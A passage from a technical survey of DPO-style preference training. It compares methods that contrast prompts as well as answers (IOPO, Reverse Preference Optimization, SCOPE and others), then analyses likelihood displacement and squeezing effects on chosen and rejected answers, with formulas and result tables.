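Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 2.8 points with the image and by 6.0 points without it. The model became better at guessing, and the image contributed less to its score than before. The extra loss terms made no measurable difference. These models weren't trained with DPO, so the result doesn't carry over directly to mDPO or C²-DPO, but it shows that a model can score higher on questions about images while relying less on the images.

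## Can comparing prompts as well as answers teach a text model what fits?

Developers of text models can use a second complete prompt instead of degrading the input. They keep the answer the same and train the model on which prompt it fits. For example, "It closes at 6 pm" fits a notice that gives Friday's closing time as 6 pm but not one that gives it as 8 pm, so the model has to read the notice to tell the two cases apart.

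### Two prompts and two answers in one loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, short for Input-Output Preference Optimization, turned this idea into a loss. Each training example holds two prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two answers, with $y_1$ written for $x_1$ and $y_2$ for $x_2$. The matched group, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, has to beat the mismatched group, $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$. The reward of a group is the sum of its two rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model then compares the two sums:

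$$p = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)+r(x_2,y_2)-r(x_1,y_2)-r(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

Each prompt occurs once in each group, so both normalising terms cancel, as they do in DPO. Let $m_1$ be the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ given $x_1$, and $m_2$ the margin of $y_2$ over $y_1$ given $x_2$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_1+m_2)$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning from two kinds of comparison, between answers to one prompt and between prompts for one answer. But the two kinds have the same total:

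$$\big[\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_1,y_2)\big]+\big[\hat r(x_2,y_2)-\hat r(x_2,y_1)\big] = \big[\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_1)\big]+\big[\hat r(x_2,y_2)-\hat r(x_1,y_2)\big]$$

On the same two pairs, IOPO differs from DPO only in adding the margins before applying the sigmoid. This sum has the same form as the gain that C²-DPO rewards in image models, except that IOPO uses a second real prompt where C²-DPO uses a degraded input.

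A response-only reward contributes nothing to this sum, because each answer's score is added once and subtracted once. The table compares three policies on the two library notices, the first giving 6 pm and the second 8 pm. A negative margin means training has shifted the policy towards the wrong answer for that notice.

| Policy | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | DPO loss, average of both pairs | IOPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
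| Favours "6 pm" with either notice | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.724 | 0.693 |
| Favours the right answer with each notice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.313 |
| Favours "6 pm" with either notice, but more with the first | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.588 | 0.313 |

The second and third policies have the same IOPO loss, although the third has become more likely to answer 6 pm when the notice gives 8 pm. IOPO rewards a preference that changes with the prompt in the right direction, even if the policy still prefers the wrong answer for one of the prompts. DPO on both pairs penalises that wrong preference.

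### Making the second prompt

Zhang and colleagues wanted models to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a formal tone, a word limit and a table. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to build a training set of 119,345 instructions, with an average of 4.4 constraints each, and answers that met every constraint. To make the second prompt, the same model added, deleted or revised constraints, with the operation chosen at random, so that the existing answer no longer complied. It then answered the new prompt and scored its answer, and only answers with full marks stayed in the data. Finally, the model checked whether the four combinations of the two prompts and two answers made sense.

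Only revising a constraint reliably makes each answer wrong for the other prompt. If $x_2$ adds a constraint to $x_1$, an answer that meets everything in $x_2$ also meets everything in $x_1$, so $y_2$ is not a mismatch for $x_1$. If $x_2$ removes a constraint, $y_1$ still fits $x_2$. The last check may catch some of these cases, and the IOPO loss handles the rest better than DPO does. When a constraint is added, the data justify only a positive $m_2$, and IOPO can reduce the loss by raising $m_2$ alone. DPO on both pairs would also push $y_1$ above $y_2$ for $x_1$, even though both answers comply.

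On IFEval, a test whose constraints a program can check, Qwen2-7B reached a strict accuracy of 59.9% with IOPO, compared with 52.7% with DPO. Llama 3.1 8B reached 78.2% with IOPO and 71.5% with DPO, which had left it below its starting point of 74.3%. The gains were smaller on the team's own test, which GPT-4o scored. There, Qwen2-7B fully followed 68.9% of instructions with several constraints after IOPO, compared with 67.2% after DPO. IOPO needs about twice the memory of DPO because it computes four combinations of prompt and answer for each example. Training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO.

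### Rewriting the prompt to suit the answer

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, object that IOPO depends on two perfect answers, which a weak model rarely produces. When they sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, they could form a pair with a perfect chosen answer for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of prompts with five or more. They also think IOPO's open-ended editing of constraints causes instability. They didn't include IOPO in their experiments, so their results don't show which method works better.

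Imperfect answers are also a problem for ordinary DPO. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. The first becomes the chosen answer because it meets more constraints, but training on the pair also teaches the model to violate E and F.

Reverse Preference Optimization edits the prompt until the chosen answer is perfect. It replaces each constraint that the answer broke with its opposite, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". With E and F reversed, the first answer meets all six constraints and the second meets only D. The method then does the same for the second answer, reversing A, B and C. Each pair of answers thus appears under two prompts with opposite labels, which is an exact reversal of the kind that no response-only reward can fit. The loss is DPO with an offset:

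$$-\log\sigma(m-\gamma g)$$

Here $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ, five in this example. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the pair needs an extra 0.25 of margin to reach the same loss.

Huang and colleagues tested Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) on SysBench, which measures how well a model obeys a system prompt over five turns. Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 62.5 after DPO and 67.1 after RPO. The 70B version scored 70.6 and 77.8, while for Qwen2.5-72B the gap was only 1.1 points. RPO makes about four times as many pairs from the same sampled answers, but the extra pairs don't explain its higher scores. DPO did no better on SysBench with 20,000 pairs than with 5,000, and RPO beat DPO when RPO used 5,000.

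The reversals are less reliable. In a manual check of 500, annotators judged 85.2% perfect and 4.0% acceptable. Another 8.4% were wrong, as when "end with an exclamation mark" became "end with a period", since an answer ending in a question mark violates both. The remaining 2.4% came from instructions with no opposite, such as writing for high-school girls. Some valid reversals are instructions that hardly anyone would give, such as keeping the topic vague so that users can't understand the rating criteria. Training on the reversals did no visible harm to arithmetic. The 8B model scored 88.1% on GSM8K, compared with 87.5% before training and 84.3% after DPO.

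### Stating the context that decides

Constraints tell the model directly what the answer should look like. Often the deciding fact is about the user's situation, and the prompt leaves it out. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose to state that context or infer it first, and only then to judge the answers. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two answers and $\hat\Delta$ a model's estimate of it. If $c$ is the true context and $\hat c$ the model's guess, then

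$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error that remains when the model has the context, and the second is the error from inferring the context wrongly. Stating the context removes the second term, so the remaining error depends on whether the model uses that context.

Pitis and colleagues made RPR, the dataset of preference reversals, to train and test that skill. Dou and colleagues' reward model failed to change its preference in 81% of cases on this dataset. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. One answer covers vitamins and history and the other covers sales, so the better answer depends on the scenario. The context is either a scenario like this or a one-sentence criterion. Without it, every model they tested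 picked the right answer about half the time, as the design intends. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, with 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing, and people agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of labels.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples from RPR and the general dataset UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct preferences when the context is present.

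| Test | Before fine-tuning | After | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, stated criterion | 86.7 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| RPR, scenario | 74.9 | 96.2 | 74.8 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9 | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| Reward Bench | 83.3 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

The RPR scores are high partly because the test resembles the training data. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because another team built it and, as in RPR, which answer is better depends on the system prompt. The gain there was 10.8 points. There was no benefit on Chatbot Arena, where the votes came from real users and GPT-4 made up the contexts afterwards.

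The fine-tuned model still often fails to follow an unusual context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction that the task was to find bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would reverse most of its preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model agreed with the original votes 51.8% of the time, down from 64.8% before fine-tuning. On Preference Bench, agreement fell from 50.5% to 29.3%.

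This is a separate reward model, not a policy trained with DPO, so a policy may learn more or less from the same pairs. DPO could use the same data format, because the scenario can be part of the prompt.

### Answers to related prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, also compare across prompts, but in a different way. They contrast the chosen answer to one prompt with the rejected answers to other prompts in the same training batch. If someone asks how photosynthesis works, a poor answer about why plants need sunlight may also be a useful example of what to avoid. For chosen answer $i$ and rejected answer $j$, the loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(s_{ij})$ over all combinations in the batch, with

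$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_j,y_{l,j})\big], \qquad \omega_{ij} \propto e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ measures how far apart the two prompts are in meaning, using a small embedding model that represents each text as a vector. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For each chosen answer, the weights sum to one.

When the prompts differ, the normalising terms no longer cancel, and the true difference in reward also contains $\beta\log Z(x_i)-\beta\log Z(x_j)$. Yin and colleagues omit this term, arguing that similar prompts should have similar values of $Z$ and that dissimilar prompts get little weight. They list this assumption as a limitation of the method.

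Their ablation used Mistral-7B and the Anthropic dialogues. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the test data.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| All combinations weighted equally | 68.4% |
| Weight of 0.8 on the prompt's own pair, the rest shared equally | 69.9% |
| Weighted by similarity of prompts | 78.5% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts give useful contrasts. The reported win rates are multiples of 1/512, which suggests a test of at most about 500 prompts and a standard error of at least two points for each figure, so the two lower scores may not differ from DPO's. The weights also give reason for doubt. With $\tau = 0.5$ and eight prompts at a distance of 1 from each other, a prompt's own pair gets a weight of 0.51 and every other combination gets 0.07. This weighting lies between the two schemes that did no better than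 DPO, so a few related prompts per batch would have to explain the whole gain. The batch-size results are consistent with this explanation, since the win rate rose from 71.5% with two prompts per processor to 78.5% with eight, and larger batches are more likely to contain related prompts.

Whatever the cause of the gain, the method doesn't teach a model which prompt an answer fits, because the loss scores each answer only under its own prompt. A reward of 1 for every chosen answer and 0 for every rejected one, regardless of the prompt, satisfies all the comparisons. The cross-prompt terms may even favour such a reward, because they place good and bad answers from different prompts on one scale.

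### Similarity to the prompt as a weight

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, measure the fit between a prompt and its chosen answer directly. Their model rewrites a user's request for an image generator, so the input $x$ is the original request and the answer is a more detailed version of it. People may prefer the images from a rewrite that has lost part of the original meaning. Sem-DPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight:

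$$W(x,y_w) = e^{-\alpha\,d(x,y_w)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in meaning between the request and the chosen rewrite. With $\alpha = 2$, a chosen rewrite at a distance of 0.5 counts 37% as much as an exact paraphrase. The weights are fixed before training, so they add almost no computation. Mohamed and colleagues report that the images matched the original request 8 to 12% better than DPO's on an automatic measure and scored 5 to 9% higher on models of human preference.

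Their theory supports the method less than they suggest. One result bounds the gap between the weighted loss and a loss that discards every pair beyond a cut-off $\tau$ by a quantity proportional to $1-e^{-\alpha\tau}$. At $\alpha = 0$ the bound is zero, even though all the weights are then 1 and no pairs are filtered out. A second result bounds the distance from request to image by the distance from request to rewrite plus the generator's error. This is the triangle inequality, which doesn't prove that training keeps the rewrite close to the request.

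The approach works for rewriting because a good rewrite should mean the same as its input, but a good answer to a question usually shouldn't mean the same as the question. "It closes at 6 pm" and "It closes at 8 pm" are about equally close in meaning to a question about closing times, so the weight would be nearly the same whether the pair was labelled correctly or not. The weight also doesn't change the comparison within each pair, so a reward that depends only on the response can still fit the data.

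### When to trust the context

In IOPO and RPR, the prompt should always be followed, but in practice a document or a user's remark in it may be wrong. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) trains models to resist misleading hints while still benefiting from good ones. Its method, SCOPE, keeps the DPO loss and changes only the preference pairs.

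SCOPE uses problems that a model gets wrong when the prompt contains a plausible but false hint, such as a mistaken answer key. The rejected answer is the model's own response to that prompt. The chosen answer is usually the model's response without the hint. If that response was wrong, the same model gets a private note that helps it produce a correct one. SCOPE trains on this pair of answers under four prompts in equal proportion: one with no hint, one with the false hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text.

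The test has 1,000 other problems in the same four versions. The last column of the table covers the problems the model solved without a hint, and gives the percentage it then got wrong because of a false hint.

| Model and training | No hint | False hint | Correct hint | Flipped by false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 18.3 |
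| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO, false hints only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 21.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
| DPO, false hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

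A warning in the prompt, with no training, gives most of the resistance to false hints. The difference lies in how the model handles correct hints. After DPO on false hints only, the Llama model solved 56.4% of problems with a correct hint and 70.9% with no hint. A model that ignored hints would score about the same in both cases, so this one had apparently learned to avoid whatever a hint suggested. That rule fits every training pair with a false hint, but it fails on pairs with a correct hint, because there the chosen answer agrees with the hint.

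For most problems, these pairs can't penalise a model for ignoring all context, although Sun and colleagues argue that they do. A model that ignores the hint and solves the problem itself reaches the chosen answer under all four prompts. Because that answer is the same each time, even a reward that depends only on the response fits the data. The trained models still used correct hints in the tests. A correct hint raised the Llama model's accuracy by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 points after SCOPE, and Qwen3-4B's by 3.6 points before and 3.1 after. DPO starts from a model that already uses its context, and these pairs did little to discourage this.

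The pairs have to match. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on unmatched and random pairs, accuracy with false hints fell from 80.7% to 72.7%. Leaving out any one of three kinds of pair (those with no hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text) changed the scores by less than two points. The researchers trained both models with a single random seed, so differences of a point or two between methods may not be reliable.

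### New pairs or a new loss?

SCOPE gets its results with the standard loss. The experiments on constraints show how much the loss matters when the preference does reverse. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on their new pairs with the plain DPO loss, and Huang and colleagues did so by setting $\gamma$ to zero. In the table below, the IOPO rows give the average of all eight scores from four tests, and the other two rows give the average SysBench score.

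| Method and model | DPO loss, ordinary pairs | DPO loss, new pairs | New loss, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOPO, Qwen2-7B | 63.9 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| IOPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Reverse Preference Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| Reverse Preference Optimization, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 61.6 | 63.1 |

The new pairs account for slightly less than half of IOPO's gain and about 60% of the gain from Reverse Preference Optimization. On exact reversals, a reward that depends only on the response can't bring the DPO loss below $\log 2$, so no new loss is needed to rule it out. The offset in Reverse Preference Optimization only requires a larger margin where the answers differ more, which doesn't make the preference depend more on the prompt. IOPO's loss may help because it allows for pairs in which one answer suits both prompts.

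Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing prompts alone, with a separate sigmoid for each answer. This averaged 64.6 for Qwen2-7B and 70.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the averages for comparing answers on the same data. This version leaves the difference between the two normalising terms in the loss, but that apparently did little harm when the prompts differed in only a few constraints.

The cause of the improvement from the new pairs is harder to identify. The ordinary pairs in the IOPO experiments contain rejected answers that Qwen2-72B generated to be worse, whereas both answers in a new pair are good for some prompt. Reverse Preference Optimization also removes contradictory constraints from its pairs. Either change could improve a model even if the preference never reversed.

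## What does training against the rejected answer do to the model?

A preference pair contains no explanation of what is wrong with the rejected answer. Yet DPO often lowers that answer's probability much further than the pair justifies, and the chosen answer's probability can fall too. Pairs with matched prompts don't prevent this, because the loss still lowers the probability of whichever answer is labelled rejected.

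### No floor under the rejected answer

The chosen answer's log-ratio has an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1, but the rejected answer's log-ratio can fall without limit as its probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can therefore drive the loss towards its minimum by suppressing the rejected answer alone.

In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. The table lists the loss for some possible policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

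| Policy | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer doubled | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.659 |
| Rejected answer cut to a hundredth | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.461 | 0.489 |
| Rejected answer almost gone, chosen answer cut to a tenth | 0.04 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.842 | 0.147 |

The last policy has by far the lowest loss, although it rarely gives the chosen answer. The ceiling is less restrictive for long answers. The reference model gave the chosen library answer a log-probability of −20, so its log-ratio could in principle rise by 20. But to reach that limit, the policy would have to write that exact sentence every time, whereas it can avoid one particular wrong sentence and still write almost anything else.

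Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three effects of DPO training: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. They explain the effects by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

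For the third policy in the table, the derivative for the rejected answer is 400 times as large as the one for the chosen answer, and the ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer. This doesn't by itself mean that the rejected answer dominates the updates. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and because $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, the factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ cancels in the parameter gradient. The loss pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal force, as the DPO gradient shows.

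Yan and colleagues also argue that separate reward models avoid the problem because their loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards. The DPO loss has the same property for its two implicit rewards. Unlike a reward model, however, a policy can lower its implicit reward for a piece of text only by making that text less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other text.

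A simulation by Yan and colleagues shows all three effects. A small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers' probabilities rose and then fell, while the two unseen answers became more likely. The simulation repeated the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, whereas DPO typically makes one pass through its data, so Yan and colleagues present it as an exaggerated picture of real training.

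### When both probabilities move together

Both answers depend on the same network parameters, so a step that lowers one log-probability usually changes the other too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and let $C$ be the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. After one small training step,

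$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Changes in the invented cases below are in units of $C$.

| Squared length of $g_w$ | Squared length of $g_l$ | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in their difference |
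|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

The difference never shrinks, because its change equals $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. But only the first case is what the developer wanted. In the second, both answers become less likely, and in the third, both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns when training on Reddit summaries. The third case matters most in safety training, where the rejected answer may be harmful.

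They report that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that the probabilities of both answers fall. One possible reason lies in the model's output layer. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function converts these to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the rest, the gradient of the first token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a squared length of 0.02. If the first token's probability is 0.01 instead, the squared length is 1.96. Answers that are already unlikely therefore tend to produce larger gradients.

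In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product of the two answers' gradients grows as the answers have more tokens in common. The gradients of whole answers can be strongly aligned even when those of individual tokens slightly oppose each other. In the library pair, the alignment would come mostly from the words the sentences share, and the opposition from "6" and "8".

DPO commonly makes the chosen answer less likely, but not inevitably, since both log-probabilities rose in some runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger argument, that the fall is inevitable. The average log-ratio over answers sampled from the reference model equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If the chosen answers are typical of the reference model, their log-ratios should be negative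 on average too. But the rejected answers can account for the whole negative average. Suppose training changes the probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and everything else from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.009 and 0.091. The average log-ratio is then −1.23, although the chosen answer has become much more likely.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability during training, is harmless if that probability moves to another wording of the same answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning, even in very simple training.

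Their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They first trained each model on the chosen tokens with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on just one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Opposed or doubtful tokens that gained |
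|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one, the probability moved mainly to variants of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals. When the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

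Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of $W_z$ with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. Training on the pair moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so token $z$'s logit changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$.

In a simplified example, each token's vector has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is $(-2, 0)$, "Never" is $(-3, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(2, 0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1, -1)$, which points towards agreement because the subtraction cancels most of the disagreement the two tokens share. A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains 2 on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training changes the token vectors too, but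 Razin and colleagues derive the same dependence on $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ for the real output layer.

For longer answers, they propose a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

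If $H_w = (2,1)$ and $H_l = (3,1)$, the score is $7 - 5 = 2$. If $H_l = (-1,2)$ instead, the score is $0 - 5 = -5$. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, where the chosen answer's probability falls when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. But computing the score takes only one pass through the data, before any preference training.

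Razin and colleagues tested the score on subsets of 512 pairs from two general preference datasets. The higher a subset's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, so shared wording is only part of what makes two answers similar to a model. The raw score also depends on length, since high-scoring pairs often have long rejected answers, so the researchers used a version that corrects for length to filter data.

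Similar answers can also affect each other across pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. After one step on a whole batch, many chosen answers had become less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between answers. The experiments with "No" and "Never" show that training on a single pair is enough to make the chosen answer less likely when the two answers are similar and training continues for longer.

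### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They took two 2024 models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both had the same label, a reward model picked between them.

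After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain these drops, because the pairs rewarded only refusal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the earlier experiment trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals still lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers also lowered it, which is less surprising because even the chosen answers in those pairs complied with the request.

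Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores stopped the refusal rate from falling. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers did too, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. The models also kept refusing after DPO on human-labelled answers from other models. The failure thus came from DPO suppressing one answer in pairs that contained almost no contrast.

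### Squeezing

The chosen answer can also lose probability because the rejected one was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions for others. They describe a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to whatever was already most likely and takes it from everything else.

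Suppose a model has written "The library closes at" and has four possible next tokens. A step of size $s$ that lowers the log-probability of token $l$ changes the logits as follows:

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l - s(1-\pi_l), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + s\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

The likeliest token gets the largest increase. The table shows the probabilities after a single large step, with $s = 1$.

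| Next token | Before | After pushing down "noon" | After pushing down "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| noon | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Training against "Noon" could lower its probability by at most 0.01, yet the probability of "8" rose by 0.10, nearly all of it from "6" and "5". The training made the correct answer less likely and a different wrong answer more likely. Training against "8", the model's most likely mistake, raises the probability of the correct answer.

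In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer can cancel this effect. If the two answers first differ at this token, both updates act on the same four logits, and together they raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected token's by the same amount. With "6" chosen and "noon" rejected, a step of the same size raises "6" to 0.41 and lowers "8" to 0.52. After that token, however, the answers continue from different text, so no upward push balances the downward push on the rejected answer. Squeezing can therefore occur at each later token, and shared parameters can carry the change to other answers.

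*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the effect to explain why running DPO for too long on answers the model did not generate makes even the desired answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links the effect to models that start repeating themselves. For vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", whose gradients stay too large even though their loss is small.

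The fading weight $\sigma(-m)$ offers limited protection because it measures how far training has separated the pair, not how unlikely the rejected answer was to begin with. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model would almost never write the rejected answer.

### What the rejected answers contribute

If suppression only did damage, developers could drop the rejected answers and fine-tune on the chosen ones. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution against judging a whole training run by the effect of one isolated push, as the squeezing analysis does. To separate the two pushes throughout training, they collected the final model's answers to prompts outside the training set. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated separately whether the next update from the chosen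 answers and the next update from the rejected ones would make those final answers more likely.

When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers accounted for most of the model's movement on prompts similar to the training data, and the rejected answers had no clear effect. On prompts from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dialogues, the chosen answers initially moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected ones moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late change.

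Wang and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers may help DPO generalise to new kinds of prompt. The measurements cannot confirm or refute this, because they show what moved the model towards its final answers, not whether those answers were good. They do suggest that the rejected answers at first restrain the model and only later help shape its behaviour.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the chosen answers matters much more than that of the rejected ones. Performance changed little when they varied the quality of only the rejected answers, but rose consistently when they improved only the chosen ones. It also rose when they improved both and kept the gap in quality between them constant.

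Their theory gives only partial support for this asymmetry. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected answers in the data, drawn independently for each input. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers that come from the reference model, this policy reproduces the chosen answers, so their quality limits the result. But the formula depends equally on the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If it becomes just as common among the rejected answers, the factor falls to 1. The formula therefore allows rejected answers to matter a great deal, and the evidence that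 their importance is limited comes from the experiments.

### Where should rejected answers come from?

The softmax example suggests using the model's own likely mistakes as rejected answers, and Yan and colleagues give similar advice. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, with answers from the model itself or from outside. The outside chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and the outside rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two tests.

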